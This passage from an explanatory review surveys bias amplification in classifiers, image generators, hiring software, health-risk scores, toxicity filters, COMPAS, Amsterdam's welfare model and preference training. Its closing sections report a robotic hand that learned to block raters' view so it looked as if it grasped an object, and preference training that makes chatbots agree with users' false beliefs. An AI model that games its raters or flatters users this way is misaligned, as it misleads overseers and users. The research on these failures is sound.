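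Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced less amplification, probably because the models memorised accidental details and never properly learned the association with inversion.

Amplification also varied greatly during training. It was strongest near the start, when the models quickly became accurate on pictures that fitted the association but did badly on those that went against it. It fell as they learned to recognise the objects, then rose slightly towards the end. Hall and colleagues suspected that the models were learning the easiest clue first. To test this, they swapped the roles, so that the models had to classify pictures as inverted or not, and the type of object defined the group. The answer was now easier to recognise than the group, and the models dampened the bias early in training.

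In a last experiment, each image was a blend of two photographs whose visibility varied. One photograph determined the correct answer and the other determined the group. When the group's photograph was faint, the models dampened the bias. Once that photograph was clearly more visible than the other, the models amplified the bias, and the amplification grew as the group became easier to see.

This is good evidence about the mechanism, because only how visible the groups were changed. It is less certain how far the result generalises, since every task used small pictures and had two answers and two groups, and the groups had no social meaning. Developers may also find the result hard to apply, because measuring how easily a model can recognise people's race or sex could mean building a model to do it.

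### Weak features and large models

Training can also amplify bias by giving too much weight to weak features, which Leino and colleagues define as features that help only slightly to predict the label. The best classifier gives each weak feature a small weight, but with limited data, the usual training method, gradient descent, gives it too much. The excess weight on one feature hardly matters, but if hundreds of weak features all point towards the same class, the excesses add up and the model predicts that class too often.

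They showed this with artificial data in which the two classes were equally common, so the best classifier would have predicted each class half the time. Each class had one strong feature, and 1,000 weak features all pointed towards one of the classes. The trained model predicted that class about 74% of the time. The effect shrank as they added training examples, and it was weaker or absent with some other training methods. Unlike falling back on the more common answer, this kind of amplification doesn't improve accuracy.

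Leino and colleagues confirmed this on real data by removing weak features from trained models. A network that predicted whether people had rated a face as attractive gave one of the two answers 7.7 percentage points too often. Keeping only the most influential features cut this excess to 0.2 points and raised accuracy slightly, from 79.6% to 79.9%. Results on other data sets varied. On one medical data set, the same method reduced a 23-point excess by less than a point.

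These experiments again compare classes instead of groups of people. They are relevant to social bias because a group may differ from others in many small ways, such as word choice or hobbies, each weakly correlated with the label. A model that gives all of these traits too much weight will exaggerate the difference between the groups.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, instead define bias amplification by the gap in accuracy between groups. They train one model on two groups together and measure the difference in test error between the groups. Then they train a separate model for each group and measure the difference again. They divide the first difference by the second to measure what training together adds, and call it amplification when the ratio is above 1. A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the outputs favour one group,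 so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier measures.

Their theory covers linear models, including a simplified stand-in for neural networks whose size they can vary. In the simplest case, the error for a group is

error = a × (distance between the learned parameters and the group's true parameters)²

where a is the variance of the group's features. The same mistake in the parameters therefore costs more in a group whose features vary more. This can produce amplification even when each group supplies half the examples and no feature is a misleading clue to the label.

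With 10,000 examples, 5,000 from each group, and more than 10,000 features, a joint model with about 10,000 parameters can just fit every example, including the noise, but only with extreme parameter values. Its errors grow for both groups, but more for the group whose features vary more, so the ratio peaks. A separate model has only 5,000 examples to fit, so it has the same problem at about 5,000 parameters. At that size, the separate models have the larger gap between groups, and the ratio falls below 1. Under these conditions, as the joint model grows far beyond 10,000 parameters, the ratio levels off somewhat above 1.

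Subramonian and colleagues also found the reverse on pictures of handwritten digits. They coloured each digit red or green at random, then gave wrong labels to 5% of the red ones and 25% of the green. Separate models did much worse on green digits than on red. A joint model did about equally well on both, because what it learned from the cleaner red examples also helped with the green.

Subramonian and colleagues' theory predicts that amplification in large models grows with training time, whereas Hall and colleagues saw it mostly fall. Both results can be right. Hall and colleagues gave their models an easy, misleading clue, which the models picked up early and relied on less later. The theory includes no such clue, and amplification comes from fitting noise, which happens late in training. Subramonian and colleagues caution that some of the mechanisms could differ in real neural networks,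 which are not linear.

### Image generators

People can count the outputs of a program that draws pictures from written prompts in the same way they count a classifier's. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) did this in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* for Stable Diffusion, which learned from captioned pictures on the web. They generated pictures of 62 occupations, using four short prompts for each, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and sampled training pictures whose captions named the same occupation. They used another program to classify each picture as showing a man or a woman, and measured how much further the generated pictures were from an even split between men and women than the training pictures.

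On average, the generated pictures were 12.6 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training pictures. For example, women made up 25% of engineers in the training pictures but only 10% in the generated ones. This looks like strong amplification.

But the prompts never mentioned gender, whereas about 60% of the captions did, and people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. In pictures of engineers whose captions gave no hint of gender, 10% of the engineers were women, the same share as in the generated pictures. The 25% figure was an average of these pictures and those whose captions gave the engineer's gender, where 40% were women.

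Seshadri and colleagues then made the comparison fairer in stages:

| Training captions compared | Prompts | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | Short prompts | 12.57 |
| Without gender words | Short prompts | 8.66 |
| Most similar to the prompts | Short prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar and without gender words | Short prompts | 4.35 |
| Any that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |
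| Without gender words | The captions themselves | 2.05 |

Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing unlike texts. This seriously challenges any study that only counts people in the training data and in the outputs. Some amplification remained, since the last two figures are small but statistically distinguishable from zero. With the closest captions, amplification was only 1.1 points for the prompt about a face but 8.7 for "A portrait photo of" someone in the same occupations, and the researchers could not fully explain what remained.

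Even with this finding, someone who types a short prompt still gets pictures in which 10% of engineers are women, compared with 25% in the training collection. But the finding does affect how a developer might address the gap. If the model closely follows the captions it learned from, rewriting them to resemble the prompts people use may help more than changing the model.

The settings used to generate pictures also affect how biased they are. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on data with a known bias, then changed only the generation settings. One of these settings is guidance, which controls how closely the picture follows the request. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the request and one without it,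 and guidance exaggerates the difference between them.

A rough calculation shows why guidance can enlarge a bias. Suppose each of two digits appears on its own background colour 90% of the time and on the other digit's colour 10% of the time, and both colours are equally common overall. A digit's own colour is then 1.8 times as common with that digit as it is overall, and the other colour is 0.2 times as common. Guidance of strength 1 roughly multiplies each colour's probability by that ratio. This gives 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 for the digit's own colour and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for the other, so about 99% of the pictures would have the digit's own colour. Real guidance only approximates this arithmetic, but Roos and colleagues found more bias with stronger guidance. The generated pictures were less biased than the data with weak guidance and few steps, and more biased than the data with strong guidance.

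The number of steps had a similar effect. On a ten-digit version of the coloured data, using few steps dampened the bias and using many amplified it. Roos and colleagues suspect that the cruder calculation with fewer steps diverts some pictures from their usual course, so more of them end up as rare combinations. They had expected that adding fresh noise along the way would also produce more rare pictures, but it produced fewer. They tentatively suggest that most paths lead to a typical picture, so a random jump is more likely to land on one of those paths.

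*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) trains an image generator on strongly biased data so that its pictures exaggerate the bias, then uses those pictures to help make a classifier less biased. If Roos and colleagues are right, how well the exaggeration works will depend on the settings.

They also used Stable Diffusion to generate portraits of lawyers. As they varied the number of steps, the share of pictures that fitted the gender stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. They did not measure the share in comparable training pictures, so this result can't show whether any of the settings amplified the bias. But the share kept rising after the quality of the pictures had levelled off, so a user could take fewer steps and get slightly less stereotyped lawyers with little loss of quality. In the experiments with a known baseline, the same trained model could dampen or amplify the bias in its data, depending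 on the settings used to generate the pictures.

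## What studies of classifiers in use have found

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose or altered the data themselves, so they knew what was wrong with it. Outsiders can rarely examine the training data or scores of a classifier in use, because vendors keep both private. Some studies can therefore show that a system is biased but not why.

### Hiring

The largest study of hiring software, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other employers. The study uses records of 4.2 million applications from December 2018 to December 2022, submitted by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish at least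 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database, using only how they played. It recommends applicants who score above 0.5, which was 58% of them at the average position. Employers are unlikely to consider the rest, since each position draws about 2,400 applications on average.

US regulators look for adverse impact, which by their rule of thumb means that one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's and that the difference is statistically significant. With all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The Black rate is 90% of the white rate, so this comparison shows no adverse impact. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion.

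Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They found adverse impact against Black applicants at 10.6% of positions, which received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. They found adverse impact against Asian applicants at 5.3% of positions, which received 14.74% of all applications from Asian applicants. If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have passed.

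Pooling results across positions can hide such gaps because differences at one position can cancel differences at another. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each job. The tool recommends 72 Black and 60 white applicants for the warehouse job, and 40 Black and 60 white applicants for the finance job. In finance, the Black rate is 67% of the white rate. Across both jobs, the tool recommends 112 of 200 Black applicants and 120 of 200 white applicants, so the Black rate is 93% of the white rate. Pooling can also hide a large gap at a few positions when many others have no gap.

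The main argument for analyzing positions separately is that US guidelines assess discrimination job by job. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official example audit appears to merge data from all of a vendor's clients. An audit that followed this example could miss everything they found.

The researchers expect that they undercounted the adverse impact, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and the analysis leaves out positions where fewer than 30 did so. They also corrected for testing hundreds of positions at once. Without that correction, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 10.6% to 17.6%.

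Adverse impact describes outcomes, so it can't show by itself that biased training data caused them. The way pymetrics builds its classifiers suggests one way this could happen. If a client's staff are mostly white and the database is more mixed, any habit of play that is slightly more common among white people will help the classifier tell the two apart. This would happen even if the client had never turned anyone away because of race. But groups might also play differently for other reasons, such as age or experience with games, or the people applying for a given job might differ in ways that matter for it. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of who would do a job well, and they did not see how pymetrics developed its models. They also didn't compare the gaps in the recommendations with gaps in the training data, so nobody can say whether the software reproduced a bias or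 amplified one.

The adverse impact is more surprising because pymetrics tries to remove it from each model before use. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. Such a constraint can equalise selection rates only among the people in the data used to check it. Later applicants may differ from them, which may be why the gaps returned.

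Employers' reliance on one vendor also makes the same people more likely to be rejected repeatedly. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If every application independently had the average 41.8% chance of failing, only about 3% of people would fail four times. Applicants can play the games only once every 330 days, so different employers judge them on the same results. Bommasani and colleagues ran the same analysis on an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies that did not share a single vendor. They found that repeated rejections were about as frequent as chance would predict.

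Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is more famous, but the evidence about it is much weaker. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five anonymous people familiar with the project. By their account, Amazon began building programs in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars, and trained them on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The programs marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They favoured CVs with verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' CVs. Amazon made the programs neutral towards the particular terms it had found, but couldn't be sure that the programs would not discriminate through other terms. Deleting the group column has the same problem. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

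The usual explanation, that most of the CVs came from men, is incomplete. If Amazon had hired men and women at the same rate, the word "women's" would not have helped to predict whom it hired, however few women applied. Either past decisions had favoured men, or the programs were learning to recognise CVs that resembled those of a mostly male group, much as a pymetrics classifier selects people who play its games like current staff. Dastin's report doesn't specify the label, so it is unclear which happened. His sources also described wider problems with the data and said the tool often recommended unqualified people, almost at random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

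In his lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, job applicant Derek Mobley claims that the company's tools reflect employers' biases and rely on biased training data. He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). In May 2025, a federal court in California gave preliminary approval for other applicants across the country to join his age discrimination claim. Workday had objected that its tools might affect people differently at each employer, for example because a tool had trained itself on that employer's staff. The court rejected this argument because the use of Workday's system to screen applicants was a single policy (Law and the Workplace, 2025, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*). The objection may matter more when the court considers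 the evidence, since adverse impact at pymetrics did vary from one position to another.

Workday has also argued that federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that appear neutral but harm one group more than others. Two appeals courts have taken that view, according to the trade publication HR Dive, though the California court had rejected it in 2017. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the judge refused to dismiss claims in the case in June 2026. None of these rulings decided whether Workday's tools are biased. The federal agency that enforces employment law had supported Mobley earlier in the case, but an executive order of April 2025 told it to stop bringing cases of this type, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private lawsuits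 may therefore become the main way to test such claims.

### A health-risk score that predicted cost

The evidence about cause is much stronger for a program that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the program's inputs, label and scores, and to the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital.

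The program uses a year of insurance claims, with race left out, to predict how much each patient's care will cost the next year. The hospital treats this cost as a measure of need. The hospital automatically identifies patients in the top 3% of scores for the extra care, and asks doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

The score is close to calibrated within each race as a forecast of cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients, so an accurate forecast of spending ranks Black patients below white patients who are equally ill. To explain the lower spending, Obermeyer and colleagues cite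 evidence that poverty makes care harder to reach, that doctors perceive Black patients differently, and that Black patients trust the health system less.

To test whether the label was responsible, they trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models had the same inputs and training method, and only the label differed. The table shows which patients each model placed in its top 3%:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
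|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients among those with the highest risk scores. Only the label had changed, so it must have caused the difference. The program's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

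Cost was a defensible choice of label, because one aim of the extra care is to save money and most of the industry predicts cost. Obermeyer and colleagues accept this, but they point out that these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, so avoidable cost would be a better fit for their purpose. The count of chronic illnesses may also be inaccurate, because people who seldom see a doctor collect fewer diagnoses. That error would probably hide illness among Black patients and make the bias look smaller than it is. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

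Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health in each band of scores would have made it 26.9%.

### Toxicity filters

Websites use classifiers to find abusive posts, and these classifiers usually learn from raters' judgements of what is offensive. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined widely used collections of labelled tweets and found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels. Classifiers trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in that dialect or by people who identified themselves as African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya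 and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections and found bias in the same direction in all five.

A higher rate of offensive labels doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, because the tweets might differ in content as well as dialect. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment and found that telling raters a tweet was in African American English made them significantly less likely to call it offensive. The tweet's words were the same, so the raters' unfamiliarity with the dialect had contributed to the original labels.

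The experiment can't rule out that the hint made the raters too lenient, because there is no objective test for offensiveness. But *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) gives a reason to think that uninformed raters are too harsh, since they may read some features of the dialect as obscene, including slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed. It also found that raters who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in the dialect as racist. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the raters' race made no difference to how they rated these posts. Telling raters about the dialect might therefore do more to correct the labels than hiring a more racially mixed group.

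Davidson and colleagues trained their own classifiers, so their results show what classifiers learn from the collections. They don't show how any website's filter behaves, since a website may use other data, set a different cut-off or have people review what the filter flags. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran a widely used commercial scoring service on tweets by prominent American drag queens. The service gave a significant number of the drag queens higher toxicity scores than it gave white nationalists. One likely cause is that words for a group of people appear too often in abusive training examples, so the classifier wrongly treats those words as signs of toxicity. But the 2021 study measured only the service's outputs, so it doesn't establish the cause.

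### COMPAS and two standards of fairness

Journalists at ProPublica drew attention to racial differences in the errors of COMPAS, the reoffending score, in *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016). They compared the scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended, according to the records | 51% | 39% |
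| Share with a higher-risk label, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share with a low-risk label, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those with a higher-risk label | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, emphasised the last row, which shows that defendants labelled higher risk reoffended at roughly the same rate in both groups.

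Both descriptions of the data are correct. Suppose a program is given everyone's true risk of reoffending, which is either 20% or 60%, and labels people with a 60% risk "high risk". In group A, 80 out of 100 people have a 60% risk, compared with 20 out of 100 in group B. The scores are perfectly calibrated within each group. Yet the program labels as high risk 32 of the 48 people in group A who will not reoffend (67%), and only 8 of the 72 in group B (11%).

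Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this conflict is almost unavoidable. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, x the average score of those who do, and y the average score of those who don't. In a calibrated group, the average score equals p, so

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

Suppose that x and y are the same in both groups. If the predictions are perfect (x = 1 and y = 0), the equation holds for any p. Otherwise its only solution is p = y / (1 − x + y), so both groups must reoffend at the same rate. When the rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, a score that is calibrated within groups must give the two groups different average scores among people who reoffend, among people who don't, or both. This result applies to any imperfect calibrated score, however accurate, whereas the conflict Liu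 and colleagues proved applies to predictors with nearly the lowest possible loss.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, gave a version for yes-or-no labels. Let v be the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend, and t the share of reoffenders who have that label. Then

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who are labeled high-risk. If v and t are equal in two groups but p is not, the groups' false positive rates must differ.

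The argument for equal error rates focuses on people who would not have reoffended. In Broward County, these people were more likely to get a damaging label if they were Black, and it does little to help them that the label was equally reliable for everyone who got it. Calibration is also a weak requirement. A program that gave every member of a group the group's average score would be perfectly calibrated, even though it ignored all individual differences.

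The case for calibration is that a judge needs a score to mean the same thing for every defendant. Equalising the error rates would generally require different cut-offs for different groups, so two people with the same risk could receive different labels. Error rates also depend on who else is in the group. If many people with a very low risk joined group A, its false positive rate would fall, even though the program would treat every existing member as before.

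Both sides relied on police and court records, which show arrests and charges, not all crimes. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, the difference between 51% and 39% comes partly from biased labels, which can also be a problem in predictive policing. A score can then be calibrated to the records but not to offending, just as the health program was calibrated to cost but not to illness. The theorem holds for any chosen outcome, but it can't show whether that outcome is fair to predict.

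### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam chose a standard of fairness before it used Smart Check, a program meant to decide which welfare applications deserved investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features such as assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that might reveal them, such as postcodes. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that the training labels were open to subjective interpretation. More than half the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

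The city first tried the model on applications it had already received, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained these results for the first model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
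| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

As with COMPAS, the direction of the bias depends on the measure used, with the first three rows showing bias in favour of Dutch applicants and the last in favour of non-Dutch ones. The city chose the measure in the second row as its standard because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. By that standard, the model was also biased against men, and it wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

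The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, so the model did not simply copy the bias of the people whose work it learned from. The pattern resembles the "bias reversal" that Rambachan and Roth described. If caseworkers investigated women and Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, fewer of those investigations would have found a problem, and a model that learned from the results would treat both groups as safer. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the subjective labels could have introduced biases of their own.

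To correct the bias against migrants, the city reweighted the training data. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to others. It did the reverse among cases not worth investigating. In the next test, the two groups had almost equal shares of people wrongly flagged. But the change widened another gap that the city had not checked, between full-time parents and other applicants.

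In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. In November 2023 the city ended the project, which had cost about €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants.

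The extra flags are easier to explain than the reversed bias. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low for real applicants, since far fewer of them needed investigation than in the training data, and that a higher cut-off would have prevented the extra flags. The reversed bias might have come from the reweighting, from a change in who applied, or partly from chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of everyone, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 22% between the sexes about one time in ten. If it wrongly flagged 25%, this would happen about one time in 45.

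The theorem rules out equality on all the measures at once when the groups differ in the share of people who need investigation. A poor model can still improve on several measures together, for instance through better labels. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes further than the theorem when it argues that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

A council of welfare recipients and advocates had opposed Smart Check from the start, considering it a threat to people's rights and disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its members did not think the existing process was fair either. After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. A data scientist who had worked on Smart Check objected that this was also a decision to accept a biased system. The city's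 entry for the model in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025. It lists the model as out of use but still describes it as treating most groups more equally than the caseworkers do.

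## Why reward training has no built-in reason to avoid bias

Amsterdam had to reweight its training data because ordinary training did nothing to even out its model's mistakes between groups. Preference training, the stage that turns a language model into a chatbot, has the same gap. The argument runs as follows:

1. Preference training makes replies with a high reward more likely. Only the KL penalty restrains it.
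2. The reward is a prediction of which reply raters would prefer.
3. A biased reply therefore gets a lower reward only if raters tended to reject replies like it.
4. If raters overlook a bias, training may leave it as it was in the base model. If they share it, training strengthens it.

The KL penalty does not prevent bias, because it penalizes any movement away from the base model's probabilities, which already reflect the prejudices in the base model's training text. The penalty applies when the model drops a stereotype, just as it does when the model picks up a new one.

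### How far training shifts a behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put the argument in exact form. They start from the known solution to the trade-off between reward and KL penalty. If training finds the best possible model, each reply to a prompt has the probability

new probability = base probability × exp(β × r) / Z

Here r is the reply's reward and β is the optimisation strength. The weight exp(β × r) grows quickly with the reward. Z is the average weight of the base model's replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

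To track one behaviour, let g be 1 for replies that show it and 0 for all others. The average of g is then the share of replies with that behaviour, and training changes it by

new share − base share = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, is the average of g × exp(β × r) minus the product of the averages of g and exp(β × r), all taken over the base model's replies. It is positive if replies with the behaviour tend to have larger weights than other replies, and negative if they tend to have smaller ones. The formula has no term for whether the behaviour is fair or accurate, so fairness and accuracy can matter only through their effect on r.

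Suppose the base model gives a stereotyped reply to some prompt 30% of the time, and β is 5. Let the reward of every other reply be 0, since only differences in reward matter. If stereotyped replies have a reward of 0.5, their weight is exp(5 × 0.5) = 12.2, while the others have a weight of 1. Z is then 0.3 × 12.2 + 0.7 = 4.35. The covariance is 0.3 × 12.2 − 0.3 × 4.35 = 2.35, so the share of stereotyped replies rises by 2.35 / 4.35 = 0.54, from 30% to 84%. The table also covers cases where the rewards are equal and where stereotyped replies have a lower reward. Its middle column shows how often raters choose the stereotyped reply, calculated from the difference in reward with the Bradley-Terry formula.

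| Reward of stereotyped replies | How often raters prefer them | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 higher than others | 62% | 30% | 84% |
| Equal to others | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 lower than others | 38% | 30% | 3.4% |

In the last row, raters reject the stereotype only 62 times in 100, yet this is enough for training to remove nearly all of it. Preference training can greatly reduce bias, but whether it does depends on whether raters more often reject the stereotype or prefer it.

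The change also depends on the base model. For a behaviour that a reply either shows or doesn't, the change includes the factor (base share) × (1 − base share), which is close to zero when the base model almost always or almost never behaves that way. If 99.9% of its replies to a prompt were stereotyped, giving those replies a reward 0.5 lower would only reduce their share to 98.8%. Shapira and colleagues mention a case where this is benign, in which a base model that is confident of a fact, whatever the user believes, has little sycophancy for training to amplify.

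The third step of the argument needs some care, because the formula also shows that training can change a bias raters don't react to, if the bias goes along with something else they like or dislike. Suppose raters care only about confidence, and confident replies have a reward 0.5 higher than hesitant ones. If 80% of the stereotyped replies are confident but only 40% of the others are, training at β = 5 raises the stereotyped share from 30% to 44%. If the stereotyped replies were the more hesitant ones, training would reduce their share, but only by luck.

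Best-of-N follows a similar rule. The change in the share is N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the fraction of the base model's replies that score no higher than the reply in question. Only the ranking of the rewards matters, so a tiny difference in reward can have a large effect. If every stereotyped reply scored just above every non-stereotyped reply, choosing the best of four would raise the stereotyped share from 30% to 76%, the chance that at least one of the four is stereotyped.

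These results assume that training reaches the exact optimum. Real training only approximates it, and the reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons. The percentages therefore illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts for any particular chatbot.

### What raters miss and what they share

Raters compare one pair of replies at a time, so they can't see a skew that shows only across many stories, such as too many of the cooks being women. The reward model also scores one reply at a time. If equally good stories about male and female cooks get the same reward, training leaves the skew unchanged.

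Casper and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem, in which the quality of an output depends on something the raters can't see. In their example, raters trained a robotic hand to grasp an object but saw only flat pictures of the scene. The hand learned to move between the object and the raters' viewpoint, which looked to them like reaching for it.

People also miss visible faults. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked a model's summaries of passages and missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Professional raters are often paid per item, so they have a reason to hurry. The experiment wasn't about prejudice, but an unstated assumption about who does which job is probably no easier to spot than a factual error.

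Collecting more comparisons mostly cancels out raters' random biases, but not a stereotype that most of them share. In the same way, more human ratings of job candidates did not remove the skew against women.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this reasoning to stress. They argue that if distressing work shifts many raters' judgements in the same direction, the shift survives averaging and can enter the reward. Developers who check quality by measuring agreement between raters would miss it, because these raters agree. The effect of stress is a hypothesis, which they propose ways to test. The statistical point holds even if that hypothesis is wrong, and it applies equally to a stereotype that most raters believe.

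Hiring a wider range of raters would make some prejudices less common among them, but it can't help with a prejudice that nearly everyone holds. Developers also choose the instructions that raters follow. When Casper and colleagues wrote their 2023 survey, they knew of no public research on how the wording of those instructions affects the results.

### A test on sycophancy

In this research, sycophancy means agreeing with a user's false belief. It is easier to study than prejudice because researchers can use questions with known answers. Casper and colleagues reported that RLHF could worsen sycophancy in some cases, but that it was unclear how much of the sycophancy RLHF had caused. Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward could account for it.

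In some prompts, a user asks a factual question and adds a guess. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and suggests that it can. In other prompts, the user challenges an answer the model has already given and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the replies.

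Replies that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than replies that corrected the user on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest. Corrections had the higher average reward on most prompts, so human preferences often discourage sycophancy.

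Shapira and colleagues then used best-of-N on replies from a different language model. A larger N produced more sycophantic replies on the prompts where the reward had favoured agreement, and fewer on those where it had favoured correction. Across all the prompts, this model was also more sycophantic after preference training than before it.

The measured tilt was likely to match the effect of best-of-N to some extent, because the same reward model sorted the prompts into two groups and picked the winning replies. But the match wasn't guaranteed, because the tilt was measured on replies that one model wrote following instructions, while best-of-N was applied to replies that another model wrote without such instructions.

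The 30–40% figure is less reliable. The instructions may have changed the style of the replies as well as their content, for instance by making the agreeable ones more encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Some prompts contained no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models were also small by the standards of large companies, which may use better ones.

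Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters would reward agreement. A reply that supports the user may feel kinder, even to a rater who knows that the user is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's false belief. They conjecture that if the second explanation matters much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies.

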